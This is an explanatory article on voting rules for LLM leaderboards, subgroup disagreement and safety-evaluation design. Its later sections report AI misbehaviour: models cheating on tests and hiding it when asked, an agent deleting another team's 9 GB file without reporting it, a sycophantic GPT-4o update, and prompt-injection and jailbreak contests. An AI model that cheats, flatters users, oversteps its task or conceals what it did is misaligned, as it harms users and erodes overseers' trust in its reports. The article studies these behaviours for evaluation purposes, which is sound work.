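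Resistance to tampering is only one consideration. HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, initially ranked models by mean win rate but used mean scores for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard. Its developers were concerned that mean win rate depends on which other models are on the list and can change a lot with small score differences.

### Protecting the votes

Arena's voters are people, so Gordienko and colleagues' figures don't measure how hard its leaderboard is to rig. Huang and colleagues cite separate research which found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings. Hiding the models' names until after the vote makes manipulation harder, but the cited research found that this doesn't fully prevent it. Other proposed defenses include requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote, and screening for suspicious votes.

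Chiang and colleagues tested a form of screening that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The test included 25 normal users and 25 abnormal users, whose prompts were highly repetitive or meaningless. At the stricter of two settings, the screening caught 13 of the 25 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. Someone trying to avoid detection would probably be harder to catch than these abnormal users.

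## Whose votes decide which model is first?

Every rule so far starts by pooling all the votes into one win table. Pooling determines how much each group of voters counts, usually in proportion to how often its members vote, before any rule picks a winner.

Suppose 70% of votes come from people writing in English, who prefer model X to model Y by 60% to 40%. The other 30% come from people writing in other languages, who prefer Y by 70% to 30%. X wins the pooled vote with 51%. If the operator weighted the two groups equally, Y would win with 55%. Y would also lead if the English share of votes fell below two-thirds. With only two models, Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and Bradley-Terry always agree, so changing the rule can't settle which group should prevail.

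### Two electorates with the same win table

Pooling also hides which votes come from the same people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with two imaginary electorates that rank the same six models. The table numbers the models from 1 to 6 and lists each ranking from best to worst.

| Electorate | Share of voters | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
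| Divided | 60% | 1-2-3-4-5-6 |
| | 40% | 6-5-4-3-2-1 |
| Mixed | 10% each | 1-2-3-6-4-5, 3-2-4-6-5-1, 3-4-1-6-2-5, 1-5-2-6-4-3, 2-5-4-6-1-3, 1-4-5-6-3-2, 1-4-5-6-2-3, 2-3-5-6-1-4, 2-3-5-6-4-1, 1-3-4-6-5-2 |

For each pair of models, 60% of voters in each electorate prefer the lower-numbered one, so the two win tables are identical. Model 1 is the Condorcet winner in both and has the highest Copeland, Borda and Bradley-Terry scores. Models 2 and 3 come next.

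Suppose people try only the leaderboard's top three models, which are Models 1, 2 and 3. These include every voter's favorite in the mixed electorate, but in the divided electorate they are the three models that 40% of voters like least. Replacing Model 3 with Model 6 would give that 40% their favorite. In the mixed electorate, the same change would be a mistake because it would remove the favorite of 20% of voters and add a model that nobody ranks above fourth.

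Any rule that uses only the win table, including ranked pairs, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries as well as the rules above, must give the same answer for these two electorates. This affects first place too, because Model 1 is the last choice of 40% of voters in the divided electorate but only 20% in the mixed one, and an operator choosing a single model for everyone might care about that difference.

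An operator could tell the divided electorate from the mixed one by linking just two votes from each person. Of the people who prefer Model 1 to Model 2, everyone in the divided electorate also prefers Model 3 to Model 4, but only half in the mixed electorate do. Arena's public data do not identify voters, so outside researchers can't use the data for this kind of check.

### How much do real groups disagree?

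The best evidence comes from Petrova, Gordon and Blindow's *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which recorded who its voters were. The three researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, the research-participant company where they work. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then chose an overall winner or called a tie. The study covered 28 models.

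Petrova and colleagues fitted a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for ties and adjusts each model's score for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. They averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the census population. This still produces one pooled ranking, but it represents the adult population better than a ranking based on whoever voted.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. But Americans aged 18 to 34 put Mistral's Magistral Medium first, while those aged 55 and over put it fifth. In Britain, Magistral Medium came second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

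Some of this movement is probably noise. Each demographic group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, or five to seven for each of the 378 pairs of models. But the groups were of similar size, so noise alone doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics.

A national leaderboard suggests that voters' country or language may also matter. The French government's compar:IA, which also ranks models with Bradley-Terry, had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 (*compar:IA*, 2026). aivancity, a French AI school, reported that compar:IA's voters put Mistral Medium 3.1 ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. The site's prompts and list of models also differ from Arena's, so French taste alone may not explain the different winner. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences, not the accuracy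 of the answers.

Khalaf and colleagues measured disagreement between language groups in Arena votes from April to July 2025. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that two randomly drawn votes came from languages whose majorities favored different models. For the five most disputed pairs, this probability was between 42% and 47%, close to its maximum of 50%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. On the most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, English speakers favored Opus across 54 comparisons, while Polish, Russian and Chinese speakers favored Gemini across only 17, 10 and 5. The measure ignores the size of each majority, so a 3–2 split among the five Chinese votes would count as a complete reversal. If each language's preference were decided by a coin toss, English would disagree with all three other languages on about one pair in eight, so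 the five most disputed of the 253 pairs would probably look much like these.

### A shortlist that no large group would reject

Haghtalab and colleagues propose judging a leaderboard by its local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a locally stable list for every k.

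In the five-vote example, a ranking that begins with A and B fails because three of the five voters prefer C to both, and the limit for a top two is one half. Borda's order of A, C, B passes, and so does C, A, B. In the divided electorate, the top three fail because 40% of voters prefer Model 6 to all of them, and the limit for a top three is one third. The ranking passes if Model 6 moves up to third place.

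Local stability can't determine whether A or C should be first. When the list has only one model, the limit is 100% of users, so any model passes. The property is useful for someone who will try several models.

The proposed algorithm builds a list of models in rounds. The first round fills about half the list with a batch chosen to satisfy as many users as possible. To test a batch, the algorithm compares each user's favorite model in it with their favorite in other batches drawn by lottery. A user counts as satisfied if their favorite in the tested batch is at least as good in about a quarter of the draws. Each later round picks a smaller batch for the users not yet satisfied, until the list is full.

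Haghtalab and colleagues offer two ways to turn this into a ranking. One makes separate lists of one, two, four, eight models and so on, then joins them in order without repeats. The other adds one model in each round. Only the first has a strong guarantee, and even that doesn't help with short lists. For a list of k models, the share of users who prefer an excluded model could be as high as about 64/k, which rules out nothing until the list has more than 64 models. The case for either method therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

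To test this, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters using Arena's public set of about 140,000 votes. They calculated a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then generated voters whose rankings varied at random around one of these category rankings, with larger categories supplying more voters.

When users' rankings varied little from their category's ranking, the ordinary Bradley-Terry order failed the test for its top four and top five. With moderate variation, it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it passed at every list length. Both new methods passed at every list length and level of variation. In the paper's sample rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first under all three methods, so the rankings differed only below first place.

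The paper's category rankings suggest that the failures come from a large group missing its favorite model, rather than a large group with nothing it likes. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro led the two largest categories, which supplied 30% of the simulated users, but came sixth in the pooled order. That share is more than a quarter or a fifth but less than a third, which fits failures at the top four and five but not at the top three. The second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of those categories and ChatGPT-4o in the other. Those two models were first and second in the pooled order, so these users still had their second choice. Local stability doesn't distinguish this from the much worse position of the 40% in the divided electorate.

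The simulation also treats each prompt category as a group of people. Someone who asks for both code and a poem belongs to two of these groups, and real people may disagree about the same poem. Haghtalab and colleagues allow for differences between tasks by treating a user with a different task as a different type of user, but they assume each type has one fixed ranking.

A real site would have to change how it collects votes to use the algorithms. It would need to recognize returning users and choose their next comparison based on their earlier answers and other people's. In one simulated run, the algorithm with the guarantee used 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each. The other used 74,150 users, who made a median of five, though some made 45. Neither algorithm can be applied to votes already collected.

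### Protecting the worst-served group

Khalaf and colleagues start from the maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability so that no rival beats the mixture on average. Their robust lottery also allows for a different balance between groups of voters. Its probabilities give the best result in the worst case, when the mixture faces the strongest rival under the least favorable balance.

The operator limits how much of the weight can move between groups, for example to 10%. If none can move, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. With no limit, all the weight can fall on a single group, so the lottery has to protect every group separately.

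In the example with X and Y, the ordinary lottery always picks X because X wins the pooled vote, but voters who write in other languages choose X over Y only 30% of the time. The fully robust lottery picks X with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3, which raises the worst result for any group from 30% to about 43%. Among English speakers, however, its win rate against Y is about 53%, compared with 60% for X alone, and its win rate against X is 43%, compared with 50%.

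Y gets the larger share because the smaller group has the more lopsided preference. Group size has no effect when the shift is unlimited, so the outcome would be the same if the second group cast 3% of the votes instead of 30%. Ignoring group size is defensible for a harm that nobody should have to bear, but it is harder to defend when the groups disagree about how chatty an answer should be. It also gives the most influence to small groups whose results are the least certain.

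In their Arena test, Khalaf and colleagues used 37,109 votes on 23 models, grouped by prompt language into English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. English prompts accounted for 71% of the votes. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust lottery split its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

Under their method, a model that beats every rival in every group gets all the probability, however the balance between groups shifts. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't beat every rival in every group. In 115 comparisons on English prompts, for example, more voters preferred OpenAI's o4 Mini to Gemini, although voters favored Gemini in the other three languages. Gemini's lead in the pooled vote therefore depended partly on how many votes came from each language.

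Khalaf and colleagues tested the lotteries on held-out votes. As they allowed larger shifts, the win rate rose for the worst-served language groups and fell modestly for the best-served ones. They found the same pattern in Petrova and colleagues' data, divided by ethnicity. The method also reduced overfitting. On Arena, the ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to choose it, while the fully robust lottery's fell by only about 2 points.

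Robust lotteries keep some of the ordinary lottery's protection against clones. A developer who adds copies of a model, or weaker versions of it, can't change the probabilities of other developers' models. But robust lotteries lose population consistency when there are three or more models, because combining two sets of voters can change which case is worst.

### Separate leaderboards

An operator could also give people with different needs separate rankings instead of pooling their votes. Arena already does this for tasks such as web development, but narrower categories have fewer votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involved SQL, a language for querying databases, so a stable SQL ranking would need between half a million and a million votes across all topics. Arena now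 has that many, but new models still have very few. If 0.6% of its votes were on SQL, Gemini 4 Carbon would have had only about 26 SQL votes in late November 2026.

Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. It reads a prompt and predicts a Bradley-Terry score for every model on that prompt. Because it learns from similar prompts, it can rank models for a question nobody has asked before. It can also combine the rankings for a person's past prompts into a personal leaderboard. Combining 100 to 250 prompts was enough to come close to the ranking for a whole category.

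They tested the idea in January 2025 by entering four versions on Arena as if each were a single model. Each version sent the visitor's prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicted would do best. The highest-scoring version reached 1389, compared with 1364 for Gemini-Exp-1206, the best single model. A 25-point lead predicts a win rate of about 54%. Picking the best of four scores probably exaggerates the lead a little, but all four versions beat Gemini-Exp-1206. When systems are compared by their lowest category score, the best version led the best single model by 51 points. This is good evidence that the best model depends on the prompt, since no single model scored as high as a system that switched between them.

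A prompt shows what task someone wants done, but not necessarily what kind of answer they prefer. If both groups in the divided electorate type the same request, a ranking for that prompt pools their votes and hides their disagreement, as the main leaderboard does. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tries to avoid this by letting readers choose what they value in an answer as well as the topic.

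*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* proposes a small portfolio of rankings as a compromise between one ranking and thousands. It fitted 389 Bradley-Terry rankings to groups of Arena votes, divided by language and task, then searched for a small portfolio that covered most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough probability of beating the other model. At one threshold, five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the pooled ranking covered only 21%.

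That comparison makes the portfolio look far better than it is. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings gets it right, and nobody has to say in advance which ranking applies. Five rankings that put the models in random order with wide gaps between them would each have an even chance of getting any given vote right, so together they would cover about 97% of votes without containing any information about the models. The rankings in the portfolio also came from narrow groups, such as Dutch prompts about creativity, and a group needed only 50 votes to qualify. With so little data, Bradley-Terry can easily produce wide gaps by chance. The paper did find wider gaps for language groups than for random groups of votes, which is some evidence that language matters.

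The paper also calculates that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice on the same pair. This can happen even with a clear majority in every contest, since a 64% to 36% split in each would cancel exactly 72% of votes. Such a split could come from groups with opposite tastes or from ordinary variation between prompts.

The paper's idea of a model portfolio is more useful. The top six in its pooled ranking included three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it offered little variety. At a stricter threshold, a more varied six covered an estimated 39% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six. These figures rely on guesses about how voters would have judged models they never saw, but the advice to avoid near-copies on a shortlist is sensible anyway.

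### The case for one pooled ranking

A pooled ranking uses all the votes. If an operator splits them into four equal groups, each group's confidence intervals are about twice as wide, which would mean about ±20 points for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Separate rankings also give developers more chances to advertise a lucky first place. In the 20 category rankings that Haghtalab and colleagues used, seven models came first at least once. Some were probably better at those tasks, but with enough categories, several models would come first by chance alone.

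Someone also has to define the groups. Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's voters by language because the data contained nothing else about who they were, but Petrova and colleagues found that age mattered more than ethnicity or politics. An operator who can choose the groups after seeing the votes may also be able to choose the winner. Pooling leaves the operator with fewer choices, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because the weights then depend on who visits the site.

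A pooled average also suits a company that must give all its staff the same model, as long as the voters resemble its staff. The company may need to reweight the votes, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data, but it doesn't need separate rankings.

An operator can keep the pooled ranking and still check whether first place depends on the mix of voters. A model that beats every rival in each group stays first under Condorcet's and Copeland's rules, however the operator weights the groups. If the leader loses to a rival in some group, the operator can report the group, the rival and the number of votes in that matchup.

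## What should a safety evaluation demand of its winner concept?

A safety evaluation should check that each model is safe enough before picking the best one. None of the voting or rating rules compared so far can make that check, because they all start from the win table, where a lost vote counts the same whether the losing answer was dangerous or just dull. The choice of rule still matters for ranking the models that pass.

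### One dangerous answer in a hundred

Suppose voters prefer a model to each rival on 56% of ordinary prompts, but on one prompt in a hundred it gives a dangerous answer, such as recommending a fatal dose of a drug, and loses the vote. Its win rate falls to 0.99 × 56%, or 55.4%. On the 400-point scale, its lead over each rival drops from 42 points to 38.

A four-point drop would be about as hard to detect as Gemini 4 Carbon's four-point lead over Argon. The model would still beat every rival, so it would still be first under Condorcet's and Copeland's rules, and a maximal lottery would pick it every time. If its rivals were evenly matched with each other, it would also be first under Borda and Bradley-Terry. It would keep its majority over each rival until nearly 11% of its answers were dangerous.

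This example assumes that voters recognize the danger and vote against it. A person who asked for dangerous information may prefer the answer that provides it. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, scores trained only on helpfulness were higher for the harmful answer in about half of the test pairs. If voters preferred every dangerous answer in the example, the model's win rate would rise to 56.4%.

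One remedy is to give dangerous answers more weight. Out of every hundred votes, the model wins about 55.4, loses about 43.6 on ordinary prompts and loses one because of a dangerous answer. It falls behind its rivals only if that one loss counts as much as about 12 ordinary losses. If it gave a dangerous answer once in a thousand prompts, the weight would have to be about 120. Lanctot and colleagues argue that the evaluator should control how much each task counts, and severity is a good reason to use that control. But the operator then has to decide how many better-written letters make up for one fatal dose, and if the weight is too low, the dangerous model stays in first place.

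An evaluation can set a separate limit on how often a model gives dangerous answers. A model that exceeds the limit cannot win, however much people like its other answers. This seems right for severe harms, while weights suit lesser faults, such as rudeness, that good answers elsewhere could reasonably offset.

Limits have drawbacks too. Someone has to choose where to set them, and ruling out a rare failure takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives dangerous answers to fewer than one prompt in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 test prompts with no dangerous answers.

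### When both answers are bad

A model can also come first because the others are worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, but any ranking of them would still have put one first.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that Arena's voters chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of about 1.8 million battles between May 2023 and August 2024, and called another 18.7% ties. The "both are bad" rate was 13.0% when both models were dated versions from OpenAI or Anthropic, and 23.2% when both were open-weight models. These votes therefore reflect a real difference between models, but ranking rules make little use of them.

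When Chen and colleagues calculated ratings, they counted a "both are bad" vote as a tie, worth half a win to each model. An operator could instead leave these votes out, but neither treatment can show that the whole field is poor. Suppose P wins 6 votes against Q, Q wins 4, and voters reject both answers 90 times. P wins by 6 to 4 if the operator drops the rejections, and by 51 to 49 if they count as ties. P would also win if those 90 voters had called both answers excellent. When there are several rivals, the two treatments can put different models first under Borda and Bradley-Terry.

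Voters rejected at least 17% of the answers they saw, counting both answers in each "both are bad" vote. The true share of unacceptable answers could be much higher, because a vote for the better answer doesn't show whether the other was acceptable. If every losing answer was also unacceptable, the share would be about 49%.

A fixed limit on these votes, such as refusing to name a winner if voters reject both answers too often, can give different results over time because voters' standards change. Chen and colleagues used 1.26 million votes on models whose versions had stayed fixed to compare each pair of models with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early period in 2023 and a later one in 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. With a limit of 20%, this group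 of pairs would have passed in 2023 and failed in 2024, although none of the models had changed.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to people becoming pickier as AI improved. The rise remained when they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and when they allowed for changes to Arena's website. It also appeared among individual voters, tracked by network address, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The data can't show whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023.

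An operator can correct for much of this by keeping some unchanged models on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues estimated the drift for each of 18 models from votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting it reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking voters separately which answer in each pair is better and whether the answers are acceptable. They advise against removing all drift, because users' needs may really have grown. That is a good reason to update a measure of satisfaction, but a limit on fatal advice shouldn't depend on what voters have become used to.

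### Eight demands

The table lists eight demands a safety evaluation might make. "Separate rates" are measured on one model at a time, such as the share of tasks on which it cheats. "Inference" marks a demand that follows from the examples above or below but that none of the cited authors proposes as a test of a safety evaluation.

| Demand | Failure it prevents | What meets it | Cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
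| Absolute limit before ranking | A popular but dangerous model wins | Separate rates with a cutoff; no rule that uses only the win table | Someone must choose the cutoff and test for rare failures | Inference |
| Worst-group or worst-task guarantee | A good average hides a bad result for one group or task | Robust lotteries, for win rates; a limit applied to every group | Each group needs enough data | Khalaf and colleagues |
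| Condorcet consistency | A model that beats every rival is not first | Copeland, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximal lotteries | Close contests need many direct votes | Lanctot and colleagues |
| Clone independence | Copies of one model change which other model wins | Ranked pairs, Schulze, maximal lotteries; separate rates | Rules out Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Bradley-Terry | Lanctot and colleagues |
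| Independence of other entrants | A third model reverses the order of two others | Separate rates; majority comparisons, if there are no cycles | Gives up indirect evidence | Gordienko and colleagues |
| Monotonicity | A model loses first place by winning more votes | Borda, Copeland, basic Bradley-Terry, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze | Rules out elimination rounds and maximal lotteries | Inference; Gordienko and colleagues use it as an assumption |
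| Resistance to rigging | A developer buys first place by training on the test | No rule fully; mean win rate did best on two benchmarks | Mean win rate can overrule a majority | Gordienko and colleagues |
| Option to declare no winner | The least bad model looks like a safe choice | Any limit that every model can fail; Condorcet's rule, but only for cycles | Buyers may still have to choose | Inference |

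No rule meets all eight demands, and some of them conflict. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method do well on the demands about votes, since both are Condorcet consistent, clone independent and monotonic. Like every deterministic Condorcet rule, they fail population consistency. They also need enough direct votes on every important pair, but this is easier once a limit has shortened the list, since ten models make only 45 pairs.

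### Limits, groups and no winner

Removing models that fail a safety limit can change the winner under some rules. If B fails the limit in the five-vote example, Borda and Bradley-Terry keep A first only if the operator still counts A's wins over B, a model that nobody should use. C is first under Condorcet's and Copeland's rules whether or not those wins count. This is a reason to combine a safety limit with a Condorcet-consistent rule, even for someone who would otherwise prefer Borda.

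A worst-group guarantee is no substitute for a limit, even if an operator treats the dangerous prompts as their own group, because Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery compares models only with each other. If the model that wins 56% of ordinary votes has only one rival, which always answers safely, the model loses every vote in the dangerous group. The fully robust lottery would still pick it about 11% of the time, because always picking the safe rival would mean losing by 56 to 44 on ordinary prompts. That compromise may be sensible when two groups have different tastes, but it is a poor way to handle fatal advice.

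The guarantee also can't exceed a 50% win rate, because a competitor could always offer the same mixture of models. A lottery could reach 50% in every group even if all the models are dangerous. For severe harms, an operator should instead apply the limit within each group, so that a model can't offset failures in Polish with good results in English. This requires more prompts. If testing one group takes 3,000, testing ten takes 30,000.

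An evaluation with a limit must also be able to report that no model won. This result differs from one where acceptable models form a cycle or are too close to separate. *Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, proposes top groups, and Khalaf and colleagues propose top tiers, but both always contain at least one model, even if every model is unacceptable.

Many buyers can keep an older system or give the task to a person, and naming a winner could lead them to overlook those options. Sometimes a hospital or company has to use one of the models, and refusing to name a winner leaves it to guess. The operator should then publish the failure rates so that buyers can see which model failed least.

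### Irrelevant rivals and lucky copies

Combining safety with other measures brings back the problem of irrelevant entrants. Gordienko and colleagues ranked models on high-school world history by averaging their ranks on accuracy, speed and length. When they ranked the 15 most accurate models this way, Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place without changing GPT-3.5's.

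If one of the measures were safety, adding a fast but unsafe model could likewise move a safe, slow model below a less safe one, even though neither model's safety had changed. Separate rates don't have this problem, because a model's failure rate doesn't depend on which other models are on the list. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this independence, because it applies to methods that start from rankings, and a rate contains more information than a ranking.

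Lanctot and colleagues note that near-duplicate models may appear because a developer is trying to influence the ranking or just testing small variations. With separate rates, copies of one model can't change another model's result, but they can still help their own developer. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and ten copies are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An operator should therefore make copies of a model share one result or limit how often a developer can retest.

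### When more votes hurt

Monotonicity requires that winning more votes never hurt a model. A reasonable-looking rule can violate this requirement by repeatedly dropping the model with the lowest Borda score and recounting the votes among the rest. The rule has some appeal because it never drops a Condorcet winner, which always has an above-average Borda score.

Suppose P, Q and R form a cycle, with 100 votes on each pair. The table shows what happens when P does better against Q and nothing else changes.

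| | P against Q | Q against R | R against P | Borda scores (P, Q, R) | Dropped | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 55–45 | 60–40 | 55–45 | 100, 105, 95 | R | P |
| **After** | 70–30 | 60–40 | 55–45 | 115, 90, 95 | Q | R |

At first, R has the lowest score and drops out, and P beats Q in the final. When P wins 15 more votes against Q, Q drops out instead, and P loses the final to R because of those extra votes.

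Single transferable vote, which Lanctot and colleagues included in their comparison, also works by elimination and can fail in the same way. Maximal lotteries can too. In the earlier cycle, extra wins over P lowered R's probability.

A basic Bradley-Terry fit is monotonic, meaning that an extra win raises the winner's score by at least as much as any other model's. This is because other models' scores move only through their links to the two models in that vote. A fit with style control can lack this property. If a model usually writes slightly longer answers than its rivals and then wins a vote with a much longer one, that win can raise the estimated effect of length on votes. The larger correction for length can then lower the model's score by more than the win raised it.

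In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues assume monotonicity so that a developer who trains on a task has no reason to hold back on it. Without monotonicity, a developer might gain by losing some comparisons on purpose. If the votes are judgments of safety, a model could then rank higher by giving a more dangerous answer.

Monotonicity protects a model only when it wins more votes. If voters like dangerous answers, a model that becomes safer will lose votes, and the rule can rank it lower and still be monotonic. The operator therefore has to make sure that voters reward safety.

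Rigging is harder to rule out. Gordienko and colleagues cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that broad classes of rules for choosing among three or more options are all open to manipulation unless a single voter decides the outcome. An operator can therefore only make cheating harder. Keeping the test questions private may do more than changing the rule, because it helps under any rule, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

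### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

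According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI launched the update because of positive results from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style, without explicit instructions about sycophancy. Its other evaluations before the release also missed the problem.

A different winner concept wouldn't have helped, because the rules all pick the same winner when comparing only an old and a new version. A limit on sycophancy or a separate check on users in distress could have stopped the launch, but only if OpenAI had measured those things.

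The strongest argument against relying on limits is that they protect only against harms someone has thought to test for, while users' complaints can reveal unexpected ones. An evaluator therefore needs a way to act on vague warnings, such as testers' sense that a model is behaving oddly, even when the model meets every limit.

The case also shows that absolute verdicts aren't necessarily safer than comparisons. OpenAI blamed the problem partly on how it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, each of which rates a single answer. Its statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The share of thumbs-up reactions is an absolute measure of approval, so requiring a minimum share would not have stopped a model that flattered people.

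Comparing each version only with the last one can also let small declines add up. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 0.1% of prompts, and the rate doubles with each of the next five versions, reaching 3.2%. If new versions usually win 56% of votes against their predecessors, even the final doubling would lower the new version's win rate by less than one percentage point. Every version could therefore beat the one before it while dangerous answers became 32 times as common. A fixed limit on their rate would catch this even if nobody noticed the trend.

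### Counting how often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports rates instead of pairwise wins. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scoring each of 20 models by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

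According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, while the rates at the high end were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Turning these rates into pairwise wins would lose the most important information, which is how often each model cheats. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks, and a model wins if only the other one cheats. If both cheat or neither does, each gets half a win. Astra would then win 53.6% of its comparisons with Neon. Two models that cheated in 50.8% and 58.0% of runs would produce the same result, because the win rate depends only on the difference between the two rates. A leaderboard based on those wins would show a gap of about 25 points for both pairs, even though the models in one pair are fairly honest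 and those in the other cheat more than half the time.

An operator can also set a limit on a rate, but has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives its interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. It would pass a 5% limit based on the estimate alone, but fail if the whole interval had to be below 5%. For a severe harm, the stricter test seems right, because uncertainty about a dangerous model should not count in its favor. But that test penalizes models with few test results, so an operator might run more tests before deciding.

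An average cheating rate can hide a bad scenario, just as an average win rate can hide a badly served group. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same 4% rate as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model might be safe for a company whose work never resembles that scenario, but disastrous for one whose work always does. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so readers can check for such scenarios.

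Gray Swan also reports each hazard separately, without combining them into an overall winner. This matters because the order of the models changes from one hazard to another. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Combining the benchmarks would require weights or a voting rule, and could produce cycles like those among accuracy, speed and length. A buyer who knows which hazards matter for a particular job can instead set a limit for each one.

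Rates are only as meaningful as the tests behind them. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of 1% per attempt could therefore sound strict but offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders have to trust that they are good. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

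### When comparison is the better test

Some safety questions have no obvious rate to measure. It is hard to say how many points out of ten a reply to a grieving teenager deserves, or exactly when persuasion becomes manipulation. Experienced counselors might still agree about which of two replies is better, so pairwise comparison is useful here, as it is for judging a friendly letter.

Comparisons may also be steadier than absolute judgments. In the first seven and a half months of 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by about 14 percentage points, according to Chen and colleagues. Over the same period, the stronger model's share of votes with a clear winner showed no trend, averaging 66.5%. This is good evidence for using comparisons to track which model is better over time, though the votes were on general quality, not safety.

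Two papers that Anthropic published in 2022, one on training a helpful and harmless assistant and the other on Constitutional AI, are early examples of pairwise safety evaluation. The researchers asked crowdworkers to compare models' answers and calculated separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separate scores let them see when training improved one at the expense of the other, which a pooled score would have hidden. But the harmlessness scores were relative, so they couldn't show whether the most harmless model was harmless enough. The Constitutional AI paper also included an absolute measure, in which crowdworkers tried to get a model to say something harmful and then rated their success from 0 to 4.

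An evaluator could also use comparisons to set a minimum standard. For each test prompt, experts would write an answer that is only just acceptable. Judges would compare it with the model's answer without knowing which was which, and the model would pass only if it almost never lost. This extends a suggestion by Chen and colleagues, who propose fixed prompts and answers to correct for drift in voters' standards. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use their baselines to rank models, but these reference answers would be used only to decide whether each model passes, so it wouldn't matter that they can't separate two very good models.

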